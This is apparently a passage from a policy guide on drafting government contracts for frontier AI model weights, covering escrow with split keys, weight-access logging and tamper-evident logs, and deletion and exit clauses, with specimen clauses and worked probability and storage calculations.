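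A US state's clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Licensing/Source Code Escrow Sample Clauses*, adds two useful duties. The contractor must update the deposit with every release and certify each year that the escrow is still in effect. The UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) also tells drafters to settle how thoroughly the agent checks the files and who pays. It advises against escrow for off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Word. A standard frontier model resembles those products, so the case for escrow is stronger for a version fine-tuned for one agency.

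No published government contract appears to put a frontier model's weights in escrow, although a redacted one might. However, an August 2025 supplement to the Pentagon's guidebook, which Trope analyses in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, tells programmes that will retrain a model to plan how they will secure rights to its weights. One of the supplement's aims is to sustain AI systems without depending on the contractor. Trope expects developers to resist, because they tend to keep their models as black boxes.

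Commercial escrow agents already offer to hold model weights. Codekeeper's *AI Escrow* advertises storage of weights, prompts and deployment settings, and a test in which Codekeeper rebuilds the system from the deposit in an isolated environment. This is a sales page, so it doesn't show that any frontier developer has agreed to such a deposit. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* says that standard escrow agreements don't typically cover weights, which is a good reason not to reuse one unchanged.

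*Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using escrow to let outsiders check a developer's earlier safety claims. The developer would deposit the exact model it has deployed and reveal it later on a schedule fixed in advance. This would help an auditor, but not an agency that has just lost its service.

### What an agency gains and what it risks

When source code is released from escrow, the customer can repair a program it already has. An agency with only API access has no copy of the model, so a release of the weights would give it the whole product. The agency still couldn't rebuild or greatly improve the model without the vendor's training data, methods and computing budget, so the main benefit of a release is time to move to another model.

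How much an agency needs that time depends on who holds the weights now. Los Alamos has its own copy of o3 and can probably start it without OpenAI, so escrow would add little. Claude Gov would also keep running in its classified cloud if Anthropic withdrew. Escrow would help most where the vendor runs the only copy that serves the agency.

The deposit exists from the first day, even if the agency never needs it. It adds another route to the weights, which an auditor must check when working out the smallest sufficient group. A faction could try to recruit the agent's staff, or it could trigger a release event and get the weights with paperwork that makes the copy look legitimate.

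*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) would give governments more than escrow does. It argues that a government needs open-weight models that no vendor can withdraw and that the government can fine-tune on classified data "with no vendor in the loop". That would be excellent for continuity, but the vendor could no longer act as a check on any later use.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recommends having at least two independent suppliers and an open-weight fallback, and regularly testing the switch between them for security-critical work. This is probably better than escrow for most agencies. The fallback may be less capable, but anyone can download it, so a faction that holds it gains no exclusive access. Escrow is worth the extra risk mainly when an agency depends on a customised model that no other supplier could replace in time.

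### What to deposit and who should hold it

Weights alone make a poor deposit because the agency would also need suitable serving software and the vendor's classifiers. *PGI 227.72* lists what a full software delivery might include, such as executable code, build procedures, libraries and test results. The equivalent for a model is the weights, the serving software, the classifiers and monitors, their settings, and instructions for starting them together. A complete package would also be more useful to a faction, so the drafter should include the safeguards and also make the weights harder to access.

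An adapter can go straight to the agency, so only the base model needs to be in escrow. The UK guidance likewise recommends delivering source code directly where the government owns the rights in specially written software.

The agent should store the files encrypted and have no part of the key. Its staff could then lose or damage the deposit but could not run the model. The agent should also be independent of both parties in its shareholdings and its income.

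Testing can undermine this arrangement, because rebuilding the model on the agent's computers creates a working copy there. A safer test is for the vendor to load the deposit files on its own servers while the agent watches and records a fingerprint of each file. The vendor then encrypts those files and hands them over. Each new version needs a new deposit, or the agency may end up paying to preserve a model it no longer uses.

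### Which events release the deposit

DoD ESI's course gives four sample release events: the publisher ceases business, has an insolvency petition outstanding after 60 days, undergoes a change of control, or breaches a material term. In each case the customer must first terminate the contract for cause.

Some of these release events are too broad for weights. Depending on how a contract defined "change of control", a takeover like SpaceX's of xAI could entitle a customer to the model's weights even though the service never stopped. Release for breach is riskier still, because a contracting officer could allege a breach and terminate the contract, and the escrow agent would have to decide whether to believe the allegation.

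An escrow clause should define withdrawal by the vendor carefully, because the buyer can cause it. Tillipman notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even as the military reportedly continued to use Claude in operations in Iran. If the clause treated any end of service as a withdrawal, a government could bar a vendor and then claim its weights. The definition should therefore leave out any interruption that the buyer's own government causes, whether by barring the vendor, failing to pay or issuing an order under its compulsory powers.

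A foreign buyer can also lose access because of US export controls. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the US government ordered a halt to all access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic disabled both. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can still pull back access. A British agency would want such an order to count as a release event, since the agency would have done nothing to cause it. But an American escrow agent probably could not lawfully hand over the files, and moving a deposit to Britain beforehand might need US permission.

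The episode also shows the value of a waiting period. A clause that required 30 days without service would not have released anything in June. The agency would have needed a fallback model in the meantime.

Neither party should certify that a release event has occurred. A court order is good evidence of liquidation because it is public and hard to fake. For a disputed withdrawal, the contract can name an independent expert, give both sides ten days to respond, and require written reasons.

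### How to limit the released copy

The sample software licence is a useful starting point because it preserves the customer's existing rights without expanding them. A licence for weights could likewise limit use to the users and purposes the contract allowed the day before release. It should also name the machines that may run the weights, require the deposited safeguards to run, forbid fine-tuning and set an end date. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products is a reasonable first guess at how long a customer needs to switch to another product.

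These terms need technical safeguards to back them up. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, points out in a report on open models that developers cannot revoke access to weights they have published. A private release to one agency exposes the weights to far fewer people, but the vendor still cannot recall them.

A secure enclave could help. It is a protected part of a computer that even administrators normally cannot read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The institute supplied test questions about biology, Anthropic supplied a model, and neither could see the other's material. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved.

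The same method might ensure that a released model runs only with its classifiers attached. But the trial used GPT-2, an old public model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and ran one evaluation in under two hours. A trillion-parameter model is over 600 times larger, and an agency would need it to serve many users every day.

### Splitting the key among five holders

Encryption protects the deposit only if no single person has the key. Secret sharing, a standard method, lets any three of five holders recover it. The key is the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve. Three holders can work out the parabola from their points, but two learn nothing about the key because parabolas through their points can cross the axis at any height.

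Suppose each holder has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, which means that the holder would help a faction or has let somebody steal the share. If these chances are independent, a faction can open the deposit when three, four or five holders are compromised:

Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00810

Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045

All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Total: 0.00856, or about 1 in 117

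Suppose three of the holders take orders from the same superior. If that superior also has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, the risk is at least 0.1, nearly twelve times higher, regardless of what the other two holders do.

If only two holders answer to the superior and always act as the superior does, a faction that controls the superior still needs at least one of the other three. Without the superior, it needs all three:

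0.1 × (1 − 0.9³) + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.028

No superior should control more than two holders. An inspector general may be independent of a department's leadership, but the president can dismiss the inspectors general of large departments, so a department's contracting office, technology office and inspector general could all answer to one person. The Government Accountability Office would be a better third holder because it works for Congress.

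Splitting the key also makes a legitimate release harder, because three absent holders can block it. If each is unavailable with probability 0.1, again independently, the figures for different thresholds are:

| Shares needed | Chance that a faction can open the deposit | Chance that absences block a release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.0815 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0815 |

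The real chance of a blocked release may be higher, because absences can have a common cause. If the vendor holds a share and goes bankrupt, its share may disappear just when the agency needs the deposit. Three of the remaining four must then cooperate, and the chance of a block rises to 0.052, or about 1 in 19. The contract should therefore provide for a successor to every holder.

The computer that combines the shares briefly contains the whole key, and anyone who copies the key from it can then use it without the holders. An enclave could also combine the shares. The holders can rehearse with a dummy file and a separate key, so rehearsing does not expose the real one.

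### Specimen clause

*Illustrative wording only. A drafter would need to adapt it to the contract and the applicable law.*

1. Within 10 days of each approved release, the Vendor shall deposit with the Agent an encrypted copy of the Model, its serving software and its Safeguards. Before encryption, the Vendor shall show the Agent that the deposited files run.
2. The Agent shall hold no share of the key. Five Key Holders shall each hold one share, and any three shares shall open the deposit. No person may appoint, dismiss or direct more than two Key Holders. Annex A names a successor to each.
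3. A Release Event occurs only if, before this contract expires, the Vendor (a) enters liquidation and no successor continues the service, or (b) ends the service for at least 30 days. An interruption that the Government causes is not a Release Event.
4. The Key Holders may release the deposit only after the Certifier, who is neither a party nor a Key Holder, confirms the Release Event in writing. The Certifier shall first give both parties 10 days to respond.
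5. After release, the Agency may run one copy on the machines in Annex B, for the users and purposes that this contract allowed on the day before the Release Event. The Agency shall keep the Safeguards running and shall not fine-tune, copy or move the Model.
6. The Agency's right to run the copy ends 180 days after release.
7. The Agent shall report every request to test, move or release the deposit to the Inspector General and the Government Accountability Office on the day it receives the request.

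## Drafting a logging clause

Under the specimen escrow clause, the agent must report every request to test, move or release the deposited copy. All other copies need a similar record, because an auditor who counts copies once a year learns little about what happened to them between counts.

### Usage logs and weight-access logs

A usage log records what people asked the model and what it answered, while a weight-access log records who copied, loaded, changed or deleted the weight files and who released a key to decrypt them.

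Only a weight-access log can reveal a new copy of the model. Suppose an administrator wants to search ten million private files. On the agency's registered copy, the requests would fill the usage log. If the administrator first copies the weights to a spare server with its own serving software, the agency's usage log won't record the requests, and the only trace will be an entry for the copying in the weight-access log. A contract needs both logs, because the weight-access log can't reveal misuse of a registered copy. It might show that the main copy ran from Monday to Friday, but not what anyone asked it.

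Software on the agency's servers writes the entries, so neither log covers a machine that isn't connected to the logging system. If somebody takes a copy of the weights away, the log may record the copying but nothing that happens afterwards. If the copy came from the vendor's storage, or was taken before logging began, the agency's log may not record it at all.

The log should therefore open with a signed inventory of every known copy of the weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the parameters of unreleased models, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*.

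American rules have mostly dealt with usage. GSA's March draft required logs of human access to government data, and it required AI systems to summarise the steps between a request and an answer, including which model handled the request. It did not require a record of who copied or loaded the weights. The June draft still defined government data as inputs and outputs, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. No public contract for a frontier model appears to require a weight-access log, though the redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's agreement might.

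Two Senate bills come closer. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026) proposes that Pentagon contractors report any theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours of discovering it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later bill that would require contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who has access to their weights and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. These duties would be useful, but a list of people with access doesn't show what they did with it, and a contractor without a good log may never discover a theft.

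Congress has already told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will cover contractors that store or host models, which could close the gap that GSA's clause leaves for companies that hold only a backup. One of the two routes for enforcing the framework is the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, but the Pentagon suspended the scheme's next phase in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. An agency that wants a weight-access log soon should therefore require one in the contract.

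### Which events to record

| Event | What the entry should contain, besides the time, account and approval number |
|---|---|
| Copying | The source, the destination and the new copy's number |
| Loading | The machine, the file's hash, and when the model started and stopped |
| Changing | The file's hash before and after |
| Releasing a key | Which copy it opens, who released it and which machine received it |
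| Deleting | Which copy, on which machine or drive, and who witnessed it |

The clause should cover automatic events too. Backup software may copy the weights every night, and each backup is another copy to guard. The clause should also cover changes to the classifiers' settings.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording decisions as well as events. An approval number shows only that someone approved a copy of the weights. If the log also records the approver's name and reason, an auditor can judge whether the copy should have been approved.

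### How hashes and append-only logs expose tampering

A hash, like the one recommended earlier for checking OpenAI's model, is a short code computed from a file that changes whenever the file does. With one common method, the code is 64 characters long, whatever the size of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code, so an agency can safely send it to outsiders.

Hashes work well for checking a known copy of the weights but are much less useful for finding stray copies, because fine-tuning or compressing a copy changes its hash.

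An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let users edit or remove old ones. The server's administrators may still be able to, so each entry should include the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 200, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. An administrator could recalculate the hashes from entry 201 onward, but the change could be detected if the log had already sent its latest hash to an outside party. If the log does this every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite entries more than an hour old.

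This makes the log tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. The outside recipient learns that somebody changed the record but cannot tell what it used to contain unless they also receive the entries. An entry that was false when the software wrote it will still pass every check.

### Retention and gaps

The 90-day rule on logs in GSA's March draft applies only to security incidents "involving Government Data", so it might not cover someone who copied the weights but took no government data. Ninety days is also too short, because an unauthorized copy may be discovered years later.

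Weight-access logs are cheap to keep. Suppose the software writes a short entry every minute, even when nothing happens, at 500 bytes each:

60 × 24 × 30 = 43,200 entries a month

43,200 × 500 bytes = 21.6 MB a month, or about 2.6 GB in ten years

That fits on a memory stick, so an agency can easily keep the log for the whole contract and ten years after the last copy is gone. Usage logs need their own retention period because they are far larger and more sensitive, since a record of everything analysts asked is worth stealing. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI use and results as records if they rely on them for decisions or official business. Agencies judge when that applies. A fixed retention period in the contract would remove some of that discretion.

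The entries written every minute also expose gaps. If twelve are missing, the log was off for about twelve minutes. On a common data-centre connection that carries 1.25 GB a second, copying a 1,000 GB model takes:

1,000 ÷ 1.25 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A faster connection could copy the weights in less time, so even a short gap in the log needs an explanation. The head of the office that runs the logging system should give it in writing to a recipient outside that office, with evidence such as a maintenance record. If the explanation isn't convincing, the agency should assume that somebody may have copied the weights, and repeat the inventory.

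### A monthly audit

In an invented example, a labour ministry has four registered copies of a model. In March its weight-access log contains 31 loading events, and the auditor compares them with the changes the ministry approved:

| Copy | Loading events | Matched to an approved change |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 14 | 14 |
| Standby | 9 | 8 |
| Test | 8 | 7 |
| Encrypted backup | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 29 |

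Even at a match rate of 94%, the auditor has to follow up both mismatches, because one unapproved copy is enough to do harm.

An auditor might find that someone loaded the standby copy at 03:12 on a Sunday. The engineer on duty explains that the power failed and the service had to restart before anyone could approve it. The auditor asks for the building's power records, checks that the hash matches the approved one, and looks in the usage log for ordinary requests during those hours. If all of this fits the engineer's account, the load was an emergency restart with missing paperwork.

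The other event is more worrying. One evening somebody loaded the test copy for 40 minutes, and its hash matches no approved version. The auditor asks:

- Who made this file, and from which copy?
- Why does the log contain no entry for copying or changing the weights?
- Where is the file now, and has anyone copied it again?
- What did people ask the model during the 40 minutes?

The answer may be innocent, such as an engineer trying out a compressed version. But the auditor can also check the number of copies. The ministry began March with four, and the log contains no copying or deletion:

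4 + 0 − 0 = 4

If the original test copy is still in place, the unknown file is a fifth copy. The log is therefore missing at least one event, and the auditor has to doubt the rest of it too.

The auditor should also check that every approved loading appears in the log. If the ministry approved 30 loadings and only 29 appear, either somebody cancelled one or the log is missing an entry.

If all 31 events had matched, that would be good evidence that people loaded the registered copies only with approval. It would not prove that the approvals were proper, because a faction might include the person who signs them. It also would not prove that people used the model within the agreed limits once it was running, or rule out a fifth copy on a machine outside the logging system. The auditor can test the system's coverage by having somebody copy a dummy file on a few servers, unannounced, and checking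 that the copies appear in the log.

### What a vendor can see without learning secrets

A vendor is often not allowed to see classified prompts. Even its cleared staff may lack access, because governments divide secret work into compartments that each need separate permission. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked seven companies with new Pentagon agreements what their cleared staff can see of queries, data and outputs under this system. She also asked whether a company's safety researchers have a say before the Pentagon uses its model, or whether the company might learn of a use only afterwards.

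Weight-access records reveal little about how a government uses a model. An entry such as "copy 3 loaded on machine 22 at 18:05 under approval 419" does not identify a mission. Anthropic cannot see the risk scores from the monitor that runs alongside Claude Gov, but those scores are based on what users ask, and loading records are not.

A contract could use the distinction in GSA's March draft, which excluded technical data, such as token counts and processing times, from government data if it revealed nothing about the government's information or its use of the system. Most loading records could meet that test.

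Log entries could still reveal sensitive information. For example, a burst of loading at a new site might suggest that an operation is near. The agency can replace site names with numbers and send the vendor its records a week late. But the delay would also give a faction a week before the vendor could notice anything, so another recipient should get the full entries immediately.

### Who should receive the logs

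An inspector general is the best candidate to receive the full log. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memorandum to senior Pentagon officials, cites the office's legal right to any personnel and materials it considers necessary. It also lists a classified evaluation of Maven from February 2026, so the office can handle secret records about AI. But the office's evaluations are slow. The memorandum follows up on recommendations from as early as August 2023, and a monthly log needs a reader every month. The president can also dismiss the inspector general.

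Cleared vendor staff know what normal loading looks like and have a strong commercial reason to care about stray copies. But they depend on the government for their clearances, and the vendor depends on it for revenue, so they may hesitate to accuse it, and it can shut them out. Even without a clearance, a vendor can receive the log's hourly hash, which would let it show later that somebody had rewritten the record.

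Congressional committees are more independent of the executive but currently have little information. On 6 July Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" of its agreements with eight AI companies. She requested the full terms by 20 July, including any changes proposed during negotiations, and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms. A committee that has never seen a contract cannot tell whether a loading event broke it. Warren did not ask in either of her July letters how many copies of the weights exist or who can read them, so even complete answers would not settle the main custody questions.

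A committee can receive the records even if they are classified. When the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) asked AI vendors which computing environments their models ran in, it offered to take the answers by classified courier. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposes an unclassified report to Congress on insider threats at AI contractors, with an optional classified annex. A quarterly log summary could be divided the same way. The unclassified part would give the number of copies and unexplained events, if the agency can declassify them, and the annex would list the machines and sites.

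Under Gillibrand's bill, a contractor's incident report would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office built GenAI.mil. The armed services committees would hear of the incident within seven days of the report. The bill names six other recipients of the report, all in the Pentagon, but not the inspector general. A contract can add the inspector general without action by Congress.

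### Specimen clause

*Illustrative wording only. A drafter would need to adapt it to the contract and the applicable law.*

1. A "Weight Event" is any copying, loading, changing or deletion of the Model's weights, any release of a key to them, and any change to the settings of the Safeguards. It includes events that software carries out automatically.
2. Before the Model first runs, the Agency, the Vendor and each Host shall sign a list of every copy they hold for this contract.
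3. Each party that holds a copy (a "Custodian") shall record every Weight Event in an append-only log, with the time, account, copy, machine, file hash and approval number. The log shall also write an entry every minute when no Weight Event occurs.
4. The Custodian shall send every entry to the Inspector General as the log writes it, and the log's latest hash to the Vendor every hour. Within seven days it shall send the Vendor each entry, with site names replaced by numbers and all mission information removed.
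5. No person who can cause or approve a Weight Event may edit or delete the log.
6. The Custodian's head of security shall explain every gap and every unapproved Weight Event to the Inspector General in writing within five working days. If the Inspector General rejects the explanation, the Custodian shall make a new inventory of copies within ten days.
7. Every three months the Agency shall report to its oversight committees in Congress the number of copies, Weight Events and unexplained entries, with a classified annex if necessary.
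8. The Custodian shall keep the log until ten years after the deletion of the last copy.

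## Drafting deletion and exit clauses

The specimen logging clause requires the log to be kept until ten years after the last copy is deleted. But a government that stops using a model may move its users and end its contracts without deleting any weights. It is unclear, for example, whether any weights were deleted when the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026.

### The removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies until 27 August. Breaking Defense reported that a March memo from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September.

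CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes the March memo's description of Anthropic's AI as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies dropped that phrase in April, probably because the district court in California had temporarily blocked the designation a week earlier. The court still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers, so the removal went ahead.

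Davies ordered military commands to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks". According to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), they were to start with systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to certify full compliance by the deadline, and some uses could get an exemption.

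Progress was slow at first. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start replacing the tools in use for operations in Iran. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and every replacement needed security approval. The former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Contractors also had to check whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic.

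On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% had moved and that the rest would move by the end of the month. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the D.C. Circuit's ruling on 25 September, four days before the deadline, so the Pentagon had no legal reason to change its plans.

Michael's percentage apparently refers to work that used Claude. It is a poor guide to the number of copies because the last 10% of that work could need the same files as the other 90%.

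### What is known about the copies

Davies's order to "remove" products could include erasing files, but many civilian agencies responded to Trump's order by cutting off access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes an instruction at the Securities and Exchange Commission to make sure Claude was "no longer visible or accessible". The Treasury reported that the models were "no longer available" in its systems. None of these statements describes what happened to the weights. The civilian agencies may have reached Claude on someone else's servers, in which case they had no weights to erase.

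The Pentagon's classified systems ran on delivered copies, probably on a cloud company's machines. The cloud company may have erased the copies, kept them in backups, or kept them running for another customer. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, during the removal. Mythos is a different model from Claude Gov, but the reports suggest that Anthropic still had government customers that a cloud company could lawfully serve.

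Anthropic cannot settle the question because it has no access to a deployed copy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems, but the court's account doesn't include a reply.

The delay also matters because, by Michael's account, the Maven work had moved months earlier. A copy that served only Maven may have sat unused since the summer, and storage administrators could probably still read it.

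### Data at the vendor and weights at the agency

The "deletion" paragraph in a contract often covers only the vendor's duty to delete the government's data, such as prompts, answers, uploaded files and training examples. The GSA drafts follow this pattern. Under the June draft, the contractor keeps ownership of the model, as Crowell & Moring note, but ownership alone doesn't require the agency to erase a copy.

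The usual deletion clause may achieve very little in a classified cloud. Anthropic can't see what Claude Gov's users type, so it has hardly any of their data to delete. The deletion duty needs to cover the weights, which the agency, its cloud company or a contractor holds.

A fine-tuned model belongs on both parties' deletion lists. If an agency trains a model on ten years of tax files, the model contains the vendor's work and may also reproduce details from the files. Deleting the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them, so the contract should require whoever has the fine-tuned version to delete it. An adapter stored separately is easier to deal with because the agency can keep it after the base model is gone.

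### What sanitisation does to a drive

Ordinary deletion usually just marks a file's space on the drive as free, and the data stays there until something overwrites it. Sanitisation makes data on a drive, tape or other medium infeasible to recover for a given level of effort.

The federal standard is Special Publication 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. NIST issued the current version, Revision 2, in September 2025. It describes three levels:

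| Level | What it involves | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting or resetting the storage that a user can normally reach | Ordinary recovery through the drive's normal connection |
| Purge | A stronger method that usually leaves the drive reusable | Recovery with advanced laboratory equipment |
| Destroy | Shredding, melting or otherwise ruining the medium | The same, and nobody can use the medium again |

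Clearing is a weak choice for weights on solid-state drives. These drives have spare areas that users can't reach, and old data may remain there after an overwrite.

A commercial cloud provider may spread one customer's files over many drives that other customers share, so it can't shred those drives when one contract ends. The practical alternative is cryptographic erasure, a form of purging. If the weights were always encrypted, destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted files unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. The method fails if a copy of the key survives or somebody has saved an unencrypted copy of the weights.

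A contract that only requires deletion "in accordance with NIST 800-88" doesn't specify the level of sanitization. Revision 2 also refers to other standards for the exact method for each type of drive, so the contract should name both the level and the method. Classified drives come under separate National Security Agency rules, which often require physical destruction.

### What a certificate proves

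A certificate of sanitisation or destruction normally identifies the storage medium by its serial number and records the method, the check that followed, the date and the person responsible. It's useful evidence that a named person put that drive through that process. A contractor that knowingly gives a federal agency a false certificate risks prosecution.

The certificate doesn't prove that the drive ever contained the weights, since an office could destroy a blank drive and fill in the form truthfully. It also doesn't prove that the drive had the only copy, or that nobody copied the file the day before. The first problem is fairly simple to solve by checking the file's hash against the inventory immediately before deletion. Solving the other two depends on how complete the inventory is.

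Contractors' certificates of compliance with the Claude ban are even weaker evidence about weights, because a company can comply by no longer using Anthropic's products in its defence work, and it may never have had the model's files.

### Eighteen files and a certificate for four

A hypothetical tax agency has four live copies of a model when it ends its contract. Its backup software keeps three snapshots (stored images of a disk at one moment) of each copy. The agency's engineers have also made two fine-tuned versions, each a complete model.

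| Files | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Live copies | 4 | 4 |
| Snapshots | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 + 12 + 2 | 18 |

The agency erases the live copies and sends the vendor a certificate that "all four production copies" are gone. The certificate is accurate, but it leaves:

18 − 4 = 14 files

An administrator could restore any of the 12 snapshots and have a working model the same day. The two fine-tuned versions can be used without restoring, and they may be the most sensitive files because they were trained on tax records. If the backup software also keeps three snapshots of each fine-tuned version, six more files remain, for a total of 20.

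The engineers should switch off automatic copying first, then make the inventory, then delete the copies. Otherwise, the backup software may take a new snapshot of a live copy an hour before they erase it.

Snapshots are also hard to delete, because the same disk image may contain case files that the agency must keep by law. The agency can avoid this problem by storing the weights on a separate disk from the start, encrypted with their own key. Destroying that key would then make the four live copies and their 12 snapshots unreadable without affecting the case files. But if the engineers saved the two fine-tuned versions unencrypted, someone would have to erase each of those separately.

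### Terms to settle before the exit

The parties should settle the details when they sign the contract, because by the time it ends they may not be on speaking terms.

The definition of what to delete should cover backups, test copies, retired versions, fine-tuned versions and any escrow deposit, including copies held by the cloud company and subcontractors. Deleting each retired version during the contract, say within 30 days of its replacement, leaves less to delete at the end. It also gives the vendor some leverage, because the vendor can withhold the next version until it receives a deletion certificate for the last retired one. The vendor loses that leverage once it has delivered the final version.

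A deadline should run from a date that is hard to change. The Pentagon's target for removing Claude slipped by 33 days in all, and exemptions could extend it further for some systems. Moving users takes time, so a contract can allow 180 days to move them and another 30 to delete the model. An exemption should name the copy it covers and the date it expires. Otherwise, the government could keep every file because one small office still needs the model.

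The best witness is probably a cleared employee of the vendor, but an agency that has just declared the vendor a security risk may refuse to let that person in. The contract should therefore name a substitute, and also a second witness from the inspector general's office. The witnesses should compare the files with the inventory, watch the deletion, and then confirm that the model no longer starts. That last test can't detect a copy elsewhere, but it will reveal a failed deletion.

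Investigators will sometimes want to keep a copy of the weights. If the weight-access log shows that somebody loaded an unknown version a week before the exit, that file is evidence, and erasing it on schedule would help whoever made it. There's much less reason to keep an unmodified version, because the vendor still has the original and a matching hash proves that the two files were identical. Investigators can keep the hash and the logs, and ask the vendor for the model if they need to test it. If a court later reverses the exit, the government can also get the model from the vendor, as long as the vendor is willing to deliver it again.

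A lawsuit can justify delaying deletion. If the parties dispute whether the vendor poisoned a delivered model, each might distrust a fresh copy from the other, so a sealed copy would be worth keeping until the case ends. Only a court or the inspector general should be able to order a hold, because a faction could start an investigation as a pretext for keeping the weights. The held file should be encrypted, with the key split between the inspector general and another body, and the hold should expire unless somebody renews it in writing.

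Each holder should pay to delete its own copies, because it decides how many to make and paying gives it a reason to make fewer. A vendor that wants more than the agreed level of deletion, such as shredding drives that the agency could safely reuse, can pay the difference. GSA's terms charge the contractor for decommissioning only in certain disputes over bias, so they don't settle who pays in an ordinary exit. However the parties split the cost, an unpaid invoice shouldn't be a reason to delay deletion.

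### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

When an agency returns a rented server, the owner can see that the agency no longer has it. Returning model weights doesn't give the owner that assurance, because copying leaves the original file unchanged and someone could have kept a copy.

A search helps only a little. Suppose an agency has 400 servers and an auditor inspects 40 at random. If one server contains a hidden copy, the chance of inspecting that server is:

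40 ÷ 400 = 0.1, or 10%

An auditor who inspects all 400 servers will find a copy stored on any of them, provided the auditor would recognise the file. The search won't find a copy on a drive in somebody's desk.

The parties therefore have to guard against unrecorded copies while the agency is still using the model. They can limit how many people can read the weights, split the key so that no single office can decrypt them, and send every record of copying to an outside recipient as it happens. If those controls worked from the first day, a complete set of certificates is fairly good evidence that the weights are gone.

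Deletion is still worth doing. Most leftover copies were probably forgotten, and an inventory will find many of them. If a copy turns up two years after someone signs a deletion certificate, nobody can plausibly claim that the contract allowed it, and the signer will have to explain where it came from.

### Specimen clause

*Illustrative wording only. A drafter would need to adapt it to the contract and the applicable law.*

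1. "Model Files" means every copy of the Model's weights that a Custodian holds for this contract, including backups, snapshots, test copies, retired versions, fine-tuned versions and any escrow deposit. It excludes an adapter that contains none of the Vendor's weights.
2. Each Custodian shall delete a retired version within 30 days of its replacement. The Agency shall stop using the Model within 180 days after this contract ends. Each Custodian shall then stop all automatic copying, complete an inventory and delete all remaining Model Files within 30 days.
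3. Each Custodian shall purge or destroy Model Files under NIST SP 800-88, Revision 2, by the methods in Annex C, or under the stricter rules that apply to classified media. Destroying a key is sufficient only for files that were always encrypted, and only if no copy of the key remains.
4. A cleared representative of the Vendor and a person whom the Inspector General appoints shall witness the deletion. If the Vendor's representative cannot attend for any reason, the substitute in Annex C shall do so.
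5. The Custodian's head of security shall certify the number of Model Files in the inventory and the number deleted, and shall list the hash, location, method and date for each. The head of security shall explain any difference between the two numbers.
6. Only a court or the Inspector General may order a Custodian to keep a Model File as evidence. The Custodian shall keep it encrypted and offline, and nobody may run it except as the order allows. The order expires after 12 months unless its issuer renews it in writing.
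7. The Vendor shall return the Government's data and then delete it within 30 days after the Agency stops using the Model, unless the law requires the Vendor to keep it.
8. Each party shall pay for its own deletion. A dispute about payment does not extend any deadline.
9. Anyone bound by this clause who later finds a Model File shall report it to the Vendor and the Inspector General within 24 hours and shall not run it. This duty continues after the contract ends.
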